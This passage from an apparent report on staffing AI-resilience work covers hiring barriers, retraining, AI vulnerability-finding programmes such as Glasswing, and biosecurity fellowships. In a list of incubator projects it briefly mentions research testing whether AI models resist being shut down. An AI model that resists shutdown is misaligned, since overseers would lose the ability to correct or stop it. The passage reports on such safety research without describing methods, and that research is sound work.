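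Many of the resilience jobs in the previous section resemble the finance and legal work. An engineer testing a patch for a pump controller or a buyer negotiating the price of respirators doesn't need an opinion on how AI might escape human control. The case for requiring such context is stronger for people who choose which utilities to help first or which threats a stockpile should cover. If employers applied this distinction consistently, they would require the context of a few leaders but not of most resilience specialists.

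It isn't clear that screening questions about values test a candidate's values. Five people on the hiring side described questions that instead tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had done and whether they used the right vocabulary. An emergency manager could care a great deal about dangerous AI and fail all of these. The manager could also learn the vocabulary in a few weeks, whereas an AI safety graduate would need years to learn emergency management.

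Fear of a bad hire pushes employers towards familiar kinds of candidates. Some interviewees said that organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk choosing the wrong person. This makes sense for a small team whose leaders have little time to supervise, as MATS Research found among research employers. A veteran of financial and professional services, commenting on the study, said that those industries accept the occasional bad hire and worry more about leaving a post open. Anyone who thinks dangerous AI is only a few years away has a particular reason to worry about long vacancies.

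Security employers elsewhere have been relaxing their requirements. In ISACA's surveys, the share who consider previous security experience when judging a candidate fell from 73 per cent in 2024 to 62 per cent in 2026, while the share who look for adaptability rose.

### Credentials from outside

Three organisations in the interview study admitted they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know which of their achievements would count. One candidate with ten years of experience in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what to build. Another tried describing the same career differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about ability or shared aims.

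Prejudice against people from particular employers may add to the problem. A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in federal, state and local government, wrote that several people had told them former government staff were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The worker replied that public health constantly involves new problems, with too little information and too few resources. They had heard the remark in general conversations and about specific projects, but never about a particular vacancy. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that anyone missed out on a job because of it. If the prejudice is common, it puts AI safety at a disadvantage in recruiting just when thousands of public-health staff have left government.

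Misreading happens in cybersecurity too, even though the profession is much older and larger. Scott Beale, chief executive of ISC2, says that a bank and a hospital would describe the same kind of AI security job differently. ISC2 has set up a coalition to help employers write such adverts and hopes to have its first guidance ready by spring 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026). A majority of ISC2's members want it to take a bolder role in AI safety and security. They may mostly be thinking of protecting their own companies' AI systems, but they are still a large pool of experienced people interested in the subject.

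### Is biosecurity already full?

Biosecurity seems to have too many applicants in some areas and too few in others. An engineering undergraduate who hoped to work on disease sensors and air monitoring reported that every suitable advert on LinkedIn had more than 300 applicants. Many of the jobs were for senior people. The student guessed that each opening had at least 50 qualified candidates and asked whether there was any point in trying.

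The 300 comes from one person's search and counts everyone who applied, and the 50 is a guess. Even if there really are more people waiting for jobs than openings, that wouldn't show that biosecurity has enough engineers, because some of the work hasn't started. For example, the cheap particle sensor on Coefficient Giving's list still needs a leader, and it is close to what this student wants to build. But a new graduate is rarely the right person to lead such a project, so the student may be right that there is no opening yet.

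A young entrant to biosecurity complained that the field isn't honest with people like them. Older colleagues advise students to skip further degrees, show initiative and start a project. But employers hire former congressional staff, people with doctorates in microbiology and engineers from Google. Several of the best-known fellowships also require or prefer a graduate degree or years of experience. The entrant argued that if most good jobs need five or ten years of preparation, advisers should say so.

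In reply, an 80,000 Hours staff member counted the biosecurity adverts on its job board in 2025. Of 287 adverts, 113 were only for people with less than five years of experience and 40 were only for people with ten years or more, which suggests that employers don't mainly want veterans. Others pointed out that adverts state a minimum, and that the person hired in a competitive round may have far more experience. The young entrant added that many of the junior listings were for part-time projects or general expressions of interest, or required a graduate degree. They estimated that someone without a doctorate could compete for at most five to ten of the entry-level jobs listed at the time.

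Another participant, who said they spoke almost every week to people capable of ambitious biosecurity work, thought many of them held back because they lacked confidence. This participant also doubted that anyone was misleading young people, since few resources yet encouraged people to enter the field. The young entrant agreed that nobody was giving bad advice on purpose. The two still disagreed about whether a typical 22-year-old should start a project now or build expertise elsewhere first, and the right choice probably varies from person to person.

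Both sides assumed that biosecurity organisations hire experienced people from other fields. The young entrant explained that a small organisation with urgent work gets more from redirecting somebody with a decade of experience than from training a beginner. This alternative route seems to be open in biosecurity, at least to people with recognised credentials, although the third link assumes it doesn't exist. The argument began with a complaint that specialists get in too easily compared with everyone else.

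Even there, supply varies by skill. In a discussion where students worried about queues of 300, a SecureBio employee said the organisation wanted more applicants for a bioinformatics engineering job on its early-warning project, which involved writing software to analyse genetic sequences. The job required two years of professional experience and no further degree, and SecureBio offered a significant bonus to anyone who suggested the right person.

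## Can researchers or AI systems do the work instead?

SecureBio's bioinformatics job was open to people who had never studied biology. If many resilience jobs are like that, a shortage of specialists matters less, because people from other fields can learn the work. It would also matter less if AI systems could do much of the work.

### Who can learn what

People in AI safety disagree about who is quickest to retrain. According to *AI security*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, security engineers can learn the necessary AI much more easily than anyone else can quickly become good at security. The AI knowledge is mostly conceptual, and people can learn it on their own or on the job, whereas security depends on a habit of looking for weak points and thinking like an attacker, which takes long practice. The guide adds that many leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience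 and sometimes reinvent methods the security profession already has.

The guide is about protecting AI systems, for example by guarding model weights or checking that countries keep to agreements on AI, so most of the jobs in it fall outside resilience work. Its argument should still apply to resilience work, because a hospital's security engineer needs less knowledge of AI than one at an AI company. But 80,000 Hours wrote the guide to persuade security professionals to switch, and the argument rests on reasoning rather than a comparison of people who tried each route.

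Senior staff at AI safety organisations make a similar claim about managers. Several said in interviews that a competent senior professional could gain a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks, whereas sound judgement and outside contacts take years to build. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety background to deal with outside institutions. The recruit learned enough within weeks and, by the organisation's account, made it far more efficient. This evidence is weak because it comes from seven interviews and one written answer, mostly from organisations in governance and field-building, and the interviewers were generalists trying to enter AI safety.

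A former head of a small AI safety group doubted that weeks would be enough. They thought it would take a lot of individual mentoring, which hardly anyone provides, and that people who say "weeks" probably have low standards. An accountant might never need to know more than they could learn in that time. But an employer would find it hard to promote someone who can't follow the field's arguments about strategy, and another organisation might later hire that person for a job that requires understanding those arguments.

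Both claims seem to contradict the view that technical people can learn to manage, but managers can rarely learn the technical side. A former civil servant who now teaches mathematics at a university shared this view, and described an attempt at one organisation to teach maths to non-technical people. The students got the basics wrong, couldn't work out why, and all dropped out.

Moving researchers into other jobs also causes problems. At one organisation interviewed, people without an operations background ran operations as if it were research, and colleagues had to correct the results. At another, researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty and were learning the job from outside courses and AI tools.

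Most of this disagreement disappears once the skills are separated.

| Who retrains | What they have to learn | How hard it is, by these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | How AI systems work | Self-study, or learning on the job |
| AI specialist | Security | Long practice |
| Senior manager | AI safety context | Weeks, though some dispute this |
| Technical researcher | Managing people | Difficult but possible |
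| Manager without technical training | Enough to set research priorities | Rarely succeeds |

The claims in all five rows could be true at once. The maths students failed at setting a research team's agenda, which people who buy respirators or run emergency exercises for a resilience project would seldom need to do. A control-system engineer is already a technical person. The table has no row for machine-learning researchers who learn to contain a cyberattack on a hospital, because nobody in these discussions suggested that they could learn this quickly.

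For most specialist tasks in resilience work, it looks faster to recruit somebody who knows the trade and teach them about AI. The exceptions are tasks close to what researchers can already do, such as writing software.

### Software engineers at SecureBio

People with software backgrounds used to contact the project leader who runs SecureBio's early-warning system for new pathogens to ask about working in biosecurity. The leader thought some of them seemed very good, but SecureBio wasn't hiring software engineers. The leader couldn't say when it would, because that depended on funding and unsettled questions of strategy.

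SecureBio later advertised two software jobs, neither of which required a background in biology. One was the bioinformatics job on the early-warning system, which had to be done in person. The other was a remote job testing advanced AI models, with a focus on biosecurity and misuse. By the definition used here, only the first is resilience work.

At first, plenty of engineers were willing to join SecureBio, but it couldn't take them on because it lacked posts, not because they didn't know biology. A fellowship that trained another 50 engineers for biosecurity at that point would only have lengthened the queue. Once SecureBio opened the posts, it got fewer applicants for the bioinformatics job than it wanted. So within one organisation, the binding constraint seems to have moved from money and strategy to people.

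That is one employee's account of one employer, and it concerns programming, which many newcomers to AI safety can already do. A programmer could not have replaced the laboratory staff who prepare SecureBio's samples. Still, someone just rejected from a research fellowship may be closer to a useful biosecurity job than they think, if the job has funding.

### OpenAI's offer to small utilities

If AI systems can do a specialist's work, retraining matters less. The largest such effort in cyber defence is OpenAI's $1 billion commitment of September 2026. Power and water companies, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply for subsidised use of Daybreak, a set of AI models and products for defenders. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the tools can help them review old code, investigate suspicious activity, find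 and rank flaws, and develop and test repairs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes the $1 billion as credit against OpenAI's own products. The commitment comes from the company, not from the separate OpenAI Foundation.

OpenAI wants defenders to use up the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027. When it announced the commitment, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had Daybreak. If they shared the money equally, each would have to use $500,000 worth in that time. Many of them are presumably not the small utilities and town governments OpenAI has in mind, so it probably needs to sign up many new users quickly.

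A town with two plant operators and no source code of its own would get little from credit alone. OpenAI accepts that access is useful only to people with the training and support to use it well. It has therefore started a pilot with MS-ISAC, a centre that shares threat information among thousands of American public bodies. The pilot will last six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It offers water utilities and other public bodies guided training and hands-on help with checking flaws and organising repairs. OpenAI did not say at the launch how many organisations would take part.

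OpenAI's response earlier in the year to the attacks on American water systems gives some evidence of what such help can do. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credit and technical assistance. It reports that their teams used this to review code and settings, confirm flaws, and write and test patches without interrupting the water supply. By the company's account, people at the utilities and state agencies made the repairs with help from AI and OpenAI's staff. It does not say how many flaws they found or fixed.

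In a follow-up in September, about a week after the $1 billion announcement, OpenAI said it would approve every verified government body for the standard version of Daybreak at half the commercial price, with training. The offer doesn't show how much of the $1 billion anyone has used. The best substitute for a count of repairs is the running tally kept by Trail of Bits, whose week of repairs OpenAI backed. About 23 per cent of the potential bugs listed there had led to accepted repairs.

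### Flaws found and flaws fixed in Project Glasswing

Anthropic has published much fuller figures for Project Glasswing. Partner organisations in the project use Anthropic's models to search software they build or maintain, and Anthropic searches other people's open-source software.

About 50 partners had access in April 2026, and in June Anthropic extended the offer to roughly 150 more organisations. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Both companies controlled the code and employed the engineers to repair it.

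CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans added about 5,500 by October, and reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of the combined total high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released, which would be one for every 14 or 15 flaws.

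The true rate could be quite different, because the partners' figures come from only 33 reports, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. One patch can also repair several flaws. But even if the real share were five times higher, about two-thirds of the flaws would still have been open.

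Anthropic depends on other people to repair flaws in open-source software. Its models flag possible flaws, which six outside security firms check before the maintainers receive a report. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 patches, according to Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, so the share known to be patched had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent. The later figure is well above the 4 per cent implied by Patrick Garrity's count, perhaps partly because Anthropic includes repairs that maintainers released without publishing an advisory.

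| Project | Flaws | Repairs | Who repaired them |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic, to October | about 135,000 verified | 9,300 | Mainly partners' own engineers |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 22 May | 1,596 reported | 97 | Maintainers |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November | 5,087 reported | 629 | Maintainers |
| Trail of Bits, with OpenAI's backing | 2,036 potential | 466 | Trail of Bits engineers and maintainers |

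The projects can't be ranked from these rows, because a "potential" bug has passed fewer checks than a "verified" one. But every row has far more flaws than repairs.

The people checking the flaws are falling further behind. In early October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them over the previous six months, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By 2 November the models had added almost 9,000 candidates, bringing the total to 37,966, while the outside firms had reviewed only a few hundred more, bringing their total to 6,376. At the earlier pace of 1,000 a month, the firms would need more than two years to review the rest, even if the models found nothing new.

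Maintainers are short of time as well. By May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, because they needed time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of its totals fell in November, after the company discovered that many flaws it had reported were duplicates of others on its own list.

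Anthropic has responded by automating more of the process. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers who sign up, without human review and with a suggested fix where possible. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional testers examined 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but already known, and one wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told the same outlet that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. The reports were most useful when they included a working attack, because an engineer could confirm the flaw at once.

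Daniel Stenberg had a much worse experience with cURL, where more than half of the reports he analysed described no vulnerability. The two results may be compatible. An outside tester checks whether the code misbehaves, but a maintainer also knows which inputs a user could realistically control and what the program never promised to protect against. Anthropic acknowledges that its scanner can misunderstand a project's security assumptions, and lets maintainers supply guidance about them. It intends the service for teams that have time to investigate more findings, and many volunteer projects don't have that time.

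A large number of flaws also does not necessarily mean much danger. Garrity attributes 442 entries in the main public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic's work, but reports in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that attackers are known to have used only two of them. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, so it has an interest in stressing the gap between flaws found and flaws used. Defenders may have repaired the other 440 in time, or most may never have been very useful to attackers. Either way, someone with security experience has to decide which flaws deserve attention first.

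Glasswing has made the ability to find software flaws much less scarce, but it has put more pressure on everyone who deals with those flaws afterwards. This counts against the idea that AI can replace missing specialists, at least for now. Anthropic (2026) said in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Work that remains at the plant

The same announcement introduced a programme for power, water and transport systems in which Anthropic supplies on-site engineers as well as its models. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source*, the programme works through the small number of companies that operators rely on to install patches. The first 11 include Hitachi, the security company CrowdStrike, and Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers.

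Operators can't easily switch these systems off, so known flaws may go unfixed for years. Mynavi News' *日立、Anthropicの重要インフラ向けサイバー防衛プログラムに参画* (2026) reports that attackers now exploit flaws much sooner after publication. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quotes a description of such systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

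When a small town has to fix a flaw in a pump controller, AI can shorten most of the computer work. A model can find the flaw, help an engineer confirm it, and draft the manufacturer's patch. It can also write tests for the contractor to run on a spare controller and compare the town's equipment records with a list of affected models. But it can't find a modem missing from those records, so someone has to inspect the site. Installing the patch also requires the plant manager's consent and an operator at the pumps.

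Suppose the whole repair takes 40 hours, 30 at a computer and ten at the plant. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster, the total falls to 13 hours. It cannot fall below ten, however good the AI becomes. And if problems become so easy to find that the town has three repairs to make instead of one, the work at the plant rises from ten hours to 30.

These numbers are invented, and a sensible utility could do better by installing several patches in one visit, or by taking its controllers off the public internet so that fewer patches were urgent. For ordinary office software, automatic updates make most visits unnecessary. But the example shows why automation can increase the need for people on site, even as it saves a lot of work elsewhere.

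### Researchers or implementers first?

AI may also change how many researchers the field needs. Most research on AI models is done on computers, where an AI system can run an experiment, see the result and try again. The employers that MATS Research interviewed already expected to need fewer junior staff.

AI is further along at finding software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of this ability, language models found less than 20 per cent of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model completed 34 of 50 attempts at multi-stage cyber operations when the company gave it the permissions available to approved testers. Adverts for penetration testers have fallen, but so have adverts for other security jobs, and nobody has shown that AI was the cause.

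Automation can also create work for researchers. Models found so many flaws that Anthropic had to hire six security research firms to check them, and it still has too few reviewers. Cheaper experiments on AI models could similarly increase the need for people who can tell which results to believe. This demand may not last, since OSS Scanner already works without the outside firms. OpenAI has described a system in which AI agents find flaws, confirm them and prepare tested repairs, and people review the results.

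Implementers do plenty of desk work too. A buyer of respirators compares suppliers and drafts contracts, and an emergency manager writes exercise plans. AI can help with all of this, so an organisation might need fewer people for it. But many organisations, such as the town with two plant operators, have never had enough staff for this work. They would probably use the time saved to catch up before cutting any jobs.

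On current evidence, AI seems likely to reduce the need for junior researchers before it reduces the need for people who install and operate things. Most fellowships train researchers, so this would make the current mix a worse fit for the available jobs. The SecureBio case suggests that some fellows could move into running projects or writing software for early-warning systems, but few could become control-system engineers soon enough to help. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in selling defences, expects AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread within months, and someone who starts training now will still be learning the job by then.

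## Which programmes recruit the missing specialists?

An experienced security engineer who wants to move into resilience work may need training, introductions to employers, or money to start a project. Few of AI safety's own programmes are designed for such a person. Kairos and Constellation's *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) lists seven non-research fellowships, which cover journalism, communications, university organising, policy in the United States and Europe, and founding organisations. One of them, Seldon Lab, is for entrepreneurs working on AI resilience, but none is specifically for security engineers, epidemiologists or infrastructure operators. The closest matches are in biosecurity, where one fellowship is in its thirteenth year.

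### A funder asks for more biosecurity training

In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* (2026), Abbey asked the organisations that bring people into AI safety to do the same for biosecurity. Abbey, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, credits recruitment programmes with much of the progress in AI safety. Biosecurity has had far fewer of them. Since AI will probably make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens, Abbey thinks biosecurity is now likely the more neglected of the two fields.

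The call concerns four defences that should work against any pathogen: protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilisation in buildings ("biohardening"), early detection, and rapid development of drugs and vaccines. These defences have little potential for misuse, so Abbey is happy to encourage almost anyone to work on them. Looking for ways around existing safeguards requires more caution, because the results could help an attacker.

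Abbey particularly wants programmes in places with a high ratio of biologists and physical engineers to software and machine-learning people, or with more political interest in biosecurity than in AI. Abbey's examples are Berlin, Brussels, Boston and Washington. This advice assumes that a programme's location affects which disciplines it attracts. That seems right, because a talk on air filtration will draw a different audience in a city full of engineering firms than in one full of software start-ups.

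People who replied to Abbey described more activity than the call mentioned. The Cambridge Biosecurity Hub had helped start the biosecurity streams at ERA and SPAR, and student research programmes in London, Oxford, Boston and elsewhere had biosecurity tracks. But the effort was new and small, and one of its coordinators had worked on it full-time for only about five months. There was no lack of volunteers to teach beginners. Three weeks before the deadline, nearly 40 people had already applied to run local versions of an introductory course.

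Another reply questioned whether people are the main shortage everywhere. Its author argued that local researchers in many poorer countries do little biosecurity work because there is hardly any disease surveillance for them to work on. The author suggested cheap pilots, such as testing pooled nasal swabs or sampling the air in schools and clinics, which would provide both warnings and work that researchers could build a career around. In those countries, a training course without a pilot might produce people with nowhere to use what they learned.

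Abbey's case relies on the Coefficient biosecurity team's research into the four defences and on the comparison with AI safety. Abbey gives no figures on vacancies or unfilled projects. The comparison is also imperfect, because a student can start studying an AI model with a laptop, while developing a new respirator requires a workshop, test equipment and eventually a manufacturer.

### Training in biological defence

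Some of what Abbey asked for arrived within months, when Pivotal scheduled its first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship for August to October 2026 in London. A grant recommended by Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team supported it. The fellowship concentrates on what protects people after prevention has failed, so most of its subjects are resilience work, including all four defences in Abbey's call. Applicants needed no background in biology, and Pivotal sought engineers, economists, founders and policy researchers as well as scientists. It also sought operators, because it expects much biodefence work not to be research.

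Pivotal expected fellows to typically finish with a paper or policy brief. Five of the 17 mentors it announced came from Blueprint Biosecurity, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and small companies. None listed a hospital or public-health agency as an affiliation. A fellow interested in respirators could learn a lot about which ones to stockpile, but would have to look elsewhere for someone with years of experience fitting them to nurses.

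The organisers think fewer than 30 people may be working full-time on these defences. If so, ten fellows taking jobs in the area would increase that number by at least a third, provided there was funding to employ them. It is too early to know how many will take such jobs. The fellowship was due to end on 2 October, and strong projects could continue for up to two more months.

Fellows in the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity programme, by contrast, stay in their jobs. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) lists the 25 people chosen for 2026 from more than 270 applicants. Ten of them worked for governments or international bodies, including the CDC, the World Health Organization and the UK Cabinet Office. The fellows attended three events, including an October workshop that took them to the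 United Nations in Geneva to meet people who work on global health and biological disarmament, according to Pandora Report (2026).

A CDC official who attends these workshops keeps whatever authority the job carries and gains contacts who may be useful in an emergency. SecureBio wanted such contacts when it advertised for a head of biosecurity response. Coefficient Giving, under its former name, also funds the fellowship, so money from the resilience portfolio already helps train specialists who mostly work outside it.

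Only one of the programmes for other disciplines requires long experience. The Council on Strategic Risks, an American security policy institute, requires at least ten years of professional or advanced academic experience for its biodefence bootcamp. *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)*, an opportunities listing, describes an online course equivalent to a condensed college semester, followed by two and a half days in person with experts and policymakers. Applicants come from national security, global health, international relations and related fields, and citizens of NATO countries and four Indo-Pacific partners get priority. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025) reports that the Council also hosted its first mid-career international fellows in 2025, alongside a meeting in Berlin on early warning. Neither notice gives the number of fellows or describes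 what they did afterwards.

### Introductions and placements

The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation designed for generalists, brought 27 people to Berkeley in summer 2026. None of the projects residents described is mainly resilience work, though some descriptions are only a line long. The closest is one resident's side project, an exercise that simulated how parts of the US government would respond if AI began to improve itself very quickly. About two-thirds of the residents worked on recruiting, training or matching people for AI safety. Others served as chiefs of staff, helped launch a set of AI scenarios, or built tools for research on AI models.

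The residency may still help resilience indirectly, because two residents organised an event for the kind of people resilience projects need. Their Lateral Workshop, planned for 11 to 13 September in Berkeley, was for mid-career and senior professionals, including people with experience in cybersecurity, government, law and operations. The organisers offered to pay participants' costs. They thought an unfamiliar field, a lack of contacts, and the financial and reputational risk of changing careers held such people back. The programme included talks, small-group discussions and individual conversations, and introduced participants to grants for career changers.

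Meeting in person may help employers who can't tell from a CV what a specialist has done. The workshop's results are not public, so it is unclear whether any participants found jobs, let alone jobs in resilience.

Another resident built Talent Commons, a directory that lets organisations search data on one another's applicants and programme participants, with those people's consent. MATS, Constellation and Kairos were preparing to try it. If it works, organisations will more easily find capable people whom others have rejected. But it will mostly contain people who have already applied to something in AI safety, so it will miss specialists, such as water engineers, who never thought of applying.

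BlueDot offers a longer introduction, the Deep Field Fellowship, which is a full-time programme in San Francisco. BlueDot promises "years of AI safety context in eight weeks", and the next round starts in February 2027 (BlueDot Impact's *Programs*). The fellowship is open to people who are new to the field, or who know one part of it and want to understand the rest, as long as they have already decided to work on it full-time. It may suit specialists whom employers turn away for lack of context, but eight weeks is a long time to spend preparing for a job that requires almost no such context.

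Placing people inside institutions gives them experience that a course can't. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs one of the seven non-research fellowships, places people in the US government and policy organisations. Pandora Report (2024) states that one Horizon biosecurity fellow was working in late 2024 as special assistant for global health security and biodefence at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The fellow was also a first-year doctoral student in biodefence, and so brought relevant training to a post close to decision-makers. This single example is little evidence of where most Horizon fellows go.

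Brown University's Biosecurity Game Changers fellowship also places people with partner institutions. Fellows work up to half-time on an operational project, by agreement with their usual employer, according to Brown Pandemic Center's *Fellowship Announcement*. The first class, in 2024, had eight people. Brown Pandemic Center's *Biosecurity Game Changers Fellowship* describes them as rising African leaders serving in global organisations. Tessa and Anemone reported that one later fellow's placement contributed to a published assessment of gaps in the world's ability to produce diagnostic tests quickly in a pandemic. Many research fellowships also produce reports, but this fellow wrote theirs with an organisation that works on the problem.

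### New projects and their founders

Specialists can also start an organisation instead of looking for a job. BlueDot Impact invites pairs of potential founders to its *Incubator Week*, where they spend five days working on a problem together. It can give them up to $200,000 within two weeks if it likes their pitch. People from biosecurity and cyber defence can apply. The 50 participants so far have raised more than $10 million from outside funders.

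The five kinds of alumni project that BlueDot describes all concern AI systems or the chips that run them. They include tests of whether models resist being shut down, defences against tampering with training data, and ways to track undeclared computing power. BlueDot says there are others, and some may be resilience projects, but the list suggests that opening a programme to biosecurity and cyber specialists does not by itself produce resilience organisations. Perhaps few of these specialists applied, or those who did found AI models easier to pitch to AI safety funders. BlueDot does ask participants for AI safety context as well as knowledge of their own subject.

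MATS also has a founding track that accepts projects in biosecurity and critical cybersecurity. One mentor in MATS's *Founding and field building* expects fellows to choose a project in the first week or two and spend the rest of the fellowship carrying it out.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *Big if True Science Accelerator (BiTS)*, funded by Coefficient Giving, is recruiting 10 to 14 scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to design research and development programmes against engineered pandemics. Each plan should be ready for a philanthropist or a DARPA-style government agency to fund. Renaissance Philanthropy expects that money will soon be easier to find than people with credible plans for spending it. It has an interest in this forecast because it trains such people, but Coefficient's staff have said much the same about the present. Applications were due on 20 September, so the cohort has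 had no time to produce results.

The programmes ask for very different amounts of a participant's time. A dash means that the organisers give no figure.

| Programme | Who can join | Time | Participants |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Frontier Biodefense Fellowship | Any background, including students | 9 weeks in person | at least 20 planned |
| Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity | Graduate students, early-career professionals | 10 months, part-time | 25 |
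| Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp | People with 10 or more years' experience | Online course and 2.5 days in person | – |
| Biosecurity Game Changers | Early- to mid-career professionals | A year, up to half-time | 8 in 2024 |
| Generator Residency | Generalists | 3 months | 27 |
| Deep Field Fellowship | People committed to full-time work on AI | 8 weeks, full-time | – |
| Incubator Week | Mainly pairs of potential founders | 5 days | 50 in total |
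| Big if True Science, biosecurity | Scientists, engineers, entrepreneurs | – | 10–14 |

The time a programme takes may matter as much as its admission rules. Pivotal's nine-week programme pays a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, equivalent to £35,000 to £46,000 a year, plus help with travel and housing. That is decent pay for a recent graduate, but a mid-career control-system engineer would probably lose income and would also need an employer willing to grant nine weeks' leave. The part-time programmes are much easier for that engineer to join, but so far they mainly teach policy and strategy.

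The biosecurity programmes together take far fewer people than the research fellowships, but their combined intake is large compared with the roughly 160 people already working full-time on existential biological risk. If a shortage of people limits biosecurity, and if the programmes work, that number should rise noticeably within two or three years.

### Security help for towns and utilities

None of these programmes sends anyone to a water plant, but schemes outside AI safety do, by lending specialists to organisations that can't afford to employ them.

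University cybersecurity clinics follow the model of legal clinics. Supervised students help small towns, charities, local hospitals and similar clients for free, usually by looking for weaknesses in their systems and recommending repairs. The students gain experience with real organisations. A clinic can take only as many clients as its staff can supervise, and the students leave at the end of term. Even a good report may change very little if the client has nobody to carry out the recommendations.

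More experienced volunteers can do some of the repairs themselves. DEF CON Franklin, a scheme that grew out of a large American hacker conference, works with the association that represents rural water systems to match security professionals with small utilities. The volunteers help with basics such as changing default passwords, setting up two-factor authentication and listing the utility's equipment. CISA recommended similar steps after the attacks in Minnesota.

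Several hundred people volunteered for DEF CON Franklin when it began in 2024, but its pilot reached only a handful of utilities in the first year, in a country with about 50,000 community water systems. The scheme was not short of willing specialists at that stage. The organisers meant to start small, so the figures don't show that utilities turned help away. Each utility has to hear about the scheme, trust a stranger with access to its controls, and free an operator to show the volunteer around. A few good organisers who know the water industry would probably help a scheme like this more than another hundred volunteers.

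Neither model requires the specialist to join AI safety, learn its vocabulary or give up a salary. An AI safety funder could pay for the supervisors and organisers and leave the specialists where they are. But volunteers have other jobs, and a utility attacked at night needs someone on duty to respond.

### Missing comparisons

Like the research fellowships, these programmes appear not to have compared their alumni with similar people who did not take part. BlueDot reports that 25 per cent of its graduates find roles it calls impactful within six months of finishing a course (BlueDot Impact), but it does not break the figure down by background, such as machine learning or nursing. Pivotal lists the employers of some of the 129 alumni of its older research fellowship, including Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also reports high satisfaction scores, but warns that these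 are easy to inflate and don't measure the impact of research.

The Johns Hopkins Center describes its 330 or more alumni by the sectors they come from, such as medicine, defence and law. This shows that the fellowship reaches many disciplines, but not what fellows did differently after the workshops. For someone who already worked at the CDC, a change of employer would be the wrong measure.

One career shows why it is hard to tell whether a fellowship brought a specialist into resilience work. When the Center announced the 2026 class in December 2025, one member worked in the European Commission's department for health emergencies. By the time Pivotal advertised its biodefence fellowship, the same person was at Blueprint Biosecurity and was one of the fellowship's mentors. Advocates of these programmes hope specialists will move from government into the resilience portfolio and begin to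 train others, as this person did. But the person had already been working on health emergencies and had applied for a biosecurity fellowship, so the move might have happened without it.

The Center rejected about 245 applicants for 2026, and those who came closest to getting in would make a useful comparison group. If it kept its rankings, it could compare the last people it accepted each year with the first it rejected, asking both groups a few years later what they work on and whom they can call in an emergency. A single year would provide too few people. If 40 per cent of the near misses and 60 per cent of the fellows later did important work in biosecurity, a study would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. A fellowship that has run for 13 years could reach that number by combining classes, but Pivotal would need about five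 cohorts.

It is even harder to tell whether recruiting specialists leads to new resilience projects. BlueDot counts money raised and Pivotal counts organisations founded, but neither reports how many founders came from security, public health or engineering, or how many projects protect anything other than AI. The accelerator for biosecurity plans should be easier to judge, because each of its 10 to 14 participants is supposed to leave with a fundable programme. If most of the plans are funded but then stall for lack of engineers, that would support the mismatch hypothesis. If they stall for lack of funders or willing users, that would count against it.

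## Do money, demand or responsibility explain the small size better?

It is too early to know whether the accelerator's plans will stall, but 2026 provides a similar, rougher test because funders suddenly had much more money for resilience work. If a shortage of specialists rather than money had been limiting the work, much of the new money should have gone unspent.

Any explanation also has to account for why resilience work is small compared with work on AI models. A shortage of good managers, for instance, would slow both. It could explain why AI safety as a whole does less than it might, but not why so little of its work is on resilience.

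### One dominant funder

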